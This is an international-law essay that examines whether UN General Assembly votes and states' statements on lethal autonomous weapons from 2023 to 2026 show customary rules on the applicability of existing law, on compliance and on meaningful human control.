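In a 2025 *Insight* for the American Society of International Law, Benjamin Perrin read the margins as a sign of momentum towards a new treaty, and campaigners read them in much the same way. Few scholars seem to have asked whether the votes are evidence of customary law.

Perrin's reading is plausible for the period he was writing about, although the turnout figures suggest less momentum than the rise from 152 to 166 votes does, and the United States changed sides later that year. His reading doesn't settle the question about custom, because states can want a treaty whether or not they believe custom already binds them. If the International Court of Justice treated these votes as it treated the yearly majorities for a nuclear convention, they would support the case for negotiating a rule on human control but would not show that states believe they are already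 bound by one.

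## What states said about their votes and have done since

In November 2023 South Africa voted for the first draft resolution on autonomous weapons but abstained on the paragraph that asked the Secretary-General for a report. Its delegate said that the report would cost too much and that states had already made their views clear in Geneva. Neither reason concerned the law, and a yes vote may likewise express policy or courtesy rather than a belief about what the law requires.

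### The explanations of 2023

Seventeen states, fewer than one in ten of those that voted, explained their votes at the committee meeting. Most focused on whether Geneva or New York was the right place for the talks. The record, UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), still contains some useful statements about law.

| State and vote | Applicability | Compliance | Human control |
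|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, no | International law "fully applies" | States should faithfully implement existing duties | Opposes new rules; thinks machines can make fewer errors |
| United States, yes | Assumes it; wants to clarify how humanitarian law applies | No statement | No statement |
| Iran, abstained | Objects to bringing in human rights | No statement | No statement |
| Türkiye, abstained | Humanitarian law applies, as to all weapons | Existing law already bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature | Weapons without meaningful human control conflict with humanitarian law |
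| Israel, abstained | Humanitarian law "fully applies" | No statement | Existing law is sufficient |
| China, abstained | No statement | No statement | Would support a future ban on fully autonomous weapons |
| Japan, yes | No statement | The Geneva group agreed on it by consensus | No statement |
| Egypt, yes | No statement | No statement | Demands it, mainly on ethical grounds |

States' explanations of their votes support the claim that existing international law applies to autonomous weapons. Russia voted no but said that existing law covers these weapons and needs no updating. It had a tactical reason to say this, since calling existing law sufficient helps a state resist new law. But that argument requires accepting that existing law applies. Poland voted yes and said it strongly supported the affirmation that international law applies. Its abstention a year later does not show that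 it had changed its mind on this point.

We can learn much less from Iran's abstention, because its objections were not about what the law on autonomous weapons requires. Iran complained that the draft did not clearly define the weapons, that human rights did not belong in a disarmament text, and that the draft praised a regional event that had excluded some states. China also complained about definitions, because the text repeatedly omitted the word "lethal". That could explain why China abstained even on the applicability paragraph.

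The United States voted yes because it thought the Secretary-General's report could help the Geneva group, but it said the time was not right to negotiate a binding instrument. It preferred draft articles on how humanitarian law applies to these weapons, which it had submitted with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Australia explained its yes vote in much the same way. Both states accepted that humanitarian law applies by proposing to clarify how it does, so their votes support the applicability claim but not the human control claim.

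The most useful remark on compliance came from Japan's delegate, who said the Geneva group had reached consensus that autonomous weapons must not be used if they are incapable of being used lawfully. The Assembly was probably referring to this consensus when it "reaffirmed" the rule in 2024. Russia, the United States, China, India and Israel all belong to the convention under which the group meets, and any of them could have blocked the consensus. Joining a consensus is not quite the same as believing in the rule, but silence from a state with a veto is fairly good evidence that it accepts a legal prohibition, and probably better evidence than its vote on a long resolution.

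Türkiye, which abstained, made the clearest legal statement on human control. It said that developing or using autonomous weapons without meaningful human control was "undesirable" and in conflict with international humanitarian law. Calling them undesirable is a policy view, but the claim that they conflict with the law is opinio juris, and a count of yes votes alone would miss it. Egypt supported the resolution and wanted human control at least as much, but its argument was ethical. Its delegate said that even if an algorithm could determine what is legal, it could never determine what is ethical. Egypt was giving a reason to create the prohibition on fully autonomous weapons that it wanted, without claiming that the prohibition already existed.

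### What Russia opposed in 2024

Russia voted no again in 2024 and this time listed the paragraphs it had opposed. The list is in the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024). It can be checked against the final text of 79/62, as adopted by the UN General Assembly:

- Preambular paragraph 1 recalls the 2023 resolution.
- Paragraph 9 notes a Human Rights Council resolution on military technology.
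- Paragraph 10 acknowledges regional and international conferences on the weapons.
- Paragraph 13 notes the Secretary-General's calls for a binding instrument.
- Operative paragraphs 7 to 12 set up the New York consultations and put the topic on the next year's agenda.

Applicability is preambular paragraph 2, compliance is paragraph 6 and the role of humans is paragraph 14. Russia opposed none of them. (This numbering also corrects the earlier inference that compliance and the role of humans were the third and eleventh paragraphs. The votes of 149 to 0 and 148 to 0 were on other matters: the challenges of new military technology and the contributions of outside organizations.)

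Russia abstained on every other paragraph that went to a separate vote, so it did not endorse the three paragraphs either. This hardly matters for applicability, because Russia repeated in the same statement that international law is "fully applicable". It also complained about the emphasis on human rights and the inconsistent use of "lethal", both of which appear in the applicability paragraph.

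On human control, the abstention matters more. Russia objected to "artificial prohibitions" and argued that autonomous weapons can be much more effective than human operators and less prone to error. A state with those views would presumably have opposed a paragraph that made human control a legal duty. Russia left paragraph 14 off its list, which suggests that it saw no such duty there.

### India's path from no to yes

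India voted no in 2023, abstained in 2024 and voted yes in committee in 2025. Its explanations don't support reading this shift as gradual acceptance of a rule. In both 2023 and 2024, it objected that a second set of talks would duplicate the work in Geneva. In 2025 it still thought Geneva was the right forum, but thanked the sponsors for trying to accommodate its concerns.

In 2023 India cast the only committee vote against the applicability paragraph, so the single plenary vote against it was probably India's too. India opposed the paragraph again in 2024 because human rights law and international criminal law lie outside the committee's subject matter, according to the Permanent Mission of India to the UN's *India’s Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Conventional Weapons Cluster* (2024). The next year the sponsors dropped criminal law from the paragraph and India abstained, as the Permanent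 Mission of India to the UN's *India’s Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Conventional Weapons Cluster* (2025) records. Its only remaining objection was to human rights law. The sponsors probably removed criminal law at least partly to win India over, which would be a diplomatic reason and not a legal one.

So far, this objection is about which committee should discuss what. But India went further in November 2025, when it voted for a separate resolution on military AI as a whole but abstained on two paragraphs. In the Permanent Mission of India to the UN's *India’s Explanations of Vote (POST VOTING)* (2025), India said that humanitarian law governs armed conflict and that India "does not accept obligations arising out of international human rights law" in that context, including for emerging technologies.

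India expressly stated its view of what the law does not require, which is about as clear as evidence of opinio juris can be. Its position conflicts with the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, in which the Court found that the main treaty on civil and political rights generally still protects people in wartime. One state's refusal doesn't defeat a widely held view, but it does mean that the claim that existing law applies to autonomous weapons is stronger for some bodies of law than for others. Hardly anyone disputes that humanitarian law covers these weapons. India openly objects to applying human rights law, while Iran and Russia have at least complained about its inclusion in these texts.

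India's statements leave the compliance claim intact, since that claim depends on humanitarian law. They say nothing about whether humans must keep control.

### What states told the Secretary-General

The 2023 resolution's request for views let governments explain their positions at greater length. Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of Submissions UNSG report on autonomous weapons* (2024) counts 91 replies, 58 of them from states or groups of states. Klare and Liang (2024), in *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*, count 73 states, well under half of the UN's members, and 33 civil society organizations. Their state count is presumably higher because many states signed joint submissions.

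The Secretary-General's report to the UN General Assembly, document A/79/88, summarizes states' views without naming the states that hold each one. It says that "many" states stressed the importance of human control and that "several" thought humanitarian law requires it, but it doesn't give exact numbers. It lists customary international law, which the resolutions never name, among the bodies of law that states considered applicable. It also says that several states considered weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law to be already prohibited.

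The submissions themselves show how differently states understand human control.

Canada and Bulgaria treated human control as a matter of existing law. Canada wrote that weapons able to operate without a degree of human control and accountability would not comply with humanitarian law. Bulgaria called human control "central" to complying with that law and said states must preserve it, above all when choosing and attacking targets.

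Austria treated limits on autonomous weapons as partly existing law and partly a new rule. It thought that autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently control would violate humanitarian law, and it wanted new regulations to secure meaningful human control over all others. It described the current law as fully applicable but not developed enough.

Fourteen states, including Chile, Nigeria, the Philippines and the State of Palestine, wrote that new binding rules are needed because humanitarian law "does not hold all the answers". Their draft treaty would ban weapons that cannot be used with meaningful human control. Twenty-two Ibero-American states submitted a 2023 summit declaration that called for new prohibitions and regulations to guarantee such control.

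Argentina, one of those 22, presented its position at least partly as policy. It wrote that meaningful human control "should be" the general principle of regulation. It suggested that states also use political declarations, codes of conduct and shared military doctrines, none of which has to create legal duties.

Canada and Bulgaria come closest to providing the evidence needed for the human control claim. Canada was confident that a requirement existed, but it also wrote that states still had to agree on what "human involvement" would mean in practice. The Secretary-General also reports the opposite view, that a single standard of human control would be inappropriate.

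If humanitarian law requires human control only because it helps armies distinguish civilians from soldiers and avoid excessive harm, the duty could disappear once a machine did these things reliably. The Secretary-General records a similar view, that control is "not an end in itself" but may help states meet various obligations. Other states tried to avoid this problem by relying on the Martens clause, a provision under which the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience protect people in cases that treaties do not cover. Several thought that using autonomous weapons without human control would likely violate it. Russia denied that these principles could be the sole basis for banning a weapon.

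The Secretary-General concluded that there is "widespread recognition" that human control is essential. But he does not represent a state, and his conclusion that international law *should* ban machines with the power to take lives implies that he thought it did not yet do so.

### Does asking for a treaty concede the point?

Many states have spent years asking for a treaty that requires human control. A sceptical reading is that they know the law does not already require it. The International Court of Justice read the yearly requests for a nuclear weapons convention in a similar way. The joint submission of the fourteen states also fits this reading, since it says outright that new rules are needed.

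States often write treaties about rules they already accept, so wanting a treaty on autonomous weapons doesn't prove that they think a rule is missing. According to A/79/88, states gave three reasons for wanting one: to continue the codification and progressive development of the law, to clarify how humanitarian law applies, and to fill gaps. Only the last clearly assumes that a rule is missing. Codification means writing down existing law, while progressive development means adding to it, so a state that asks for both hasn't said whether it thinks a requirement of human control is already law or would be new.

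States can ask for a treaty against an act without conceding that the act is legal, as they did with genocide. In 1946 the General Assembly affirmed that genocide was a crime under international law and, in the same resolution, asked for work on a draft convention. When states adopted the Genocide Convention two years later, they *confirmed* in its first article that genocide was a crime.

In the autonomous weapons resolutions, though, the Assembly never affirmed a duty of human control in the way it affirmed the crime of genocide.

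A call for a treaty therefore does not show by itself whether a state thinks the rule is already law; that depends on what the state says alongside it. Bulgaria supported a new protocol to clarify what existing law already contains, so its call does not concede that the rule is missing. The fourteen states largely do concede this, at least for the specific rules in their draft. A state can also doubt the need for a treaty while accepting the rule. Canada said it was unclear what gaps a new instrument would fill, although it thought that weapons without human control were already unlawful.

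A few states, as different as Türkiye and Canada, have clearly said that the law requires human control, but many more statements are about what the law should become. This support falls well short of the broad and representative acceptance that the International Law Commission asks for.

### The Geneva talks in 2025 and 2026

Support for negotiations kept growing after the two resolutions. In September 2025, 42 states told the Geneva group that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of its working draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). A year later the group agreed on a text. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the 128 countries in the talks had settled on a definition of the weapons, as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The definition partly answers the complaint that nobody knew what the resolutions were about, but it can't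 show what states had in mind when they voted in 2023 and 2024.

The parties to the convention then met in November 2026 to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, but the proposal failed. According to the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the conference agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding.

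Deen (2026) reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that the United States and Russia resisted a binding treaty most strongly. Deen quotes Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, who said that states chose "elaborate" over "negotiate" and dropped the words "prohibitions and restrictions" at Russia's insistence.

Russia's position had not changed since 2023. The American position had hardened from "not yet" to a broader suspicion of international rules on AI. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that when the United States voted against the general resolution on military AI in 2025, it warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology. This is a policy objection, and it does not show what the United States thinks existing law requires.

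The weak text of the November outcome is weak evidence of what most states believe, because under the consensus rule one state can remove a phrase that more than a hundred others want. But it does show that states could not agree even on whether future rules should bind them, which makes it harder to argue that they all regard a duty of human control as already binding. The applicability and compliance claims don't depend on the outcome, because neither requires a new instrument.

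### Is there a practice of human control?

A customary rule would also need a general practice, and so far there is little. Some national policies support one. Canada told the Secretary-General that humans must stay appropriately involved in the use of force and that it reviews the legality of all new weapons, and a 2023 US Defense Department directive required designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". But a commander could exercise judgment by launching a weapon that then picks its own targets, and the department can rewrite its own directive, which makes it look more like policy than a legal duty. According to the Associated Press, activists say that armed drones able to strike on their own have appeared in some conflict zones but not on a wide scale, while AFP reports that countries are already developing and using weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention.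 Several states also pointed out to the Secretary-General that automatic air defences had operated for decades without legal controversy, though they did not think such systems should count as lethal autonomous weapons. Most armies probably still keep a person involved in most attacks, but they may do so because the technology is unreliable or because commanders dislike giving up control, in which case the practice would not establish a legal rule.
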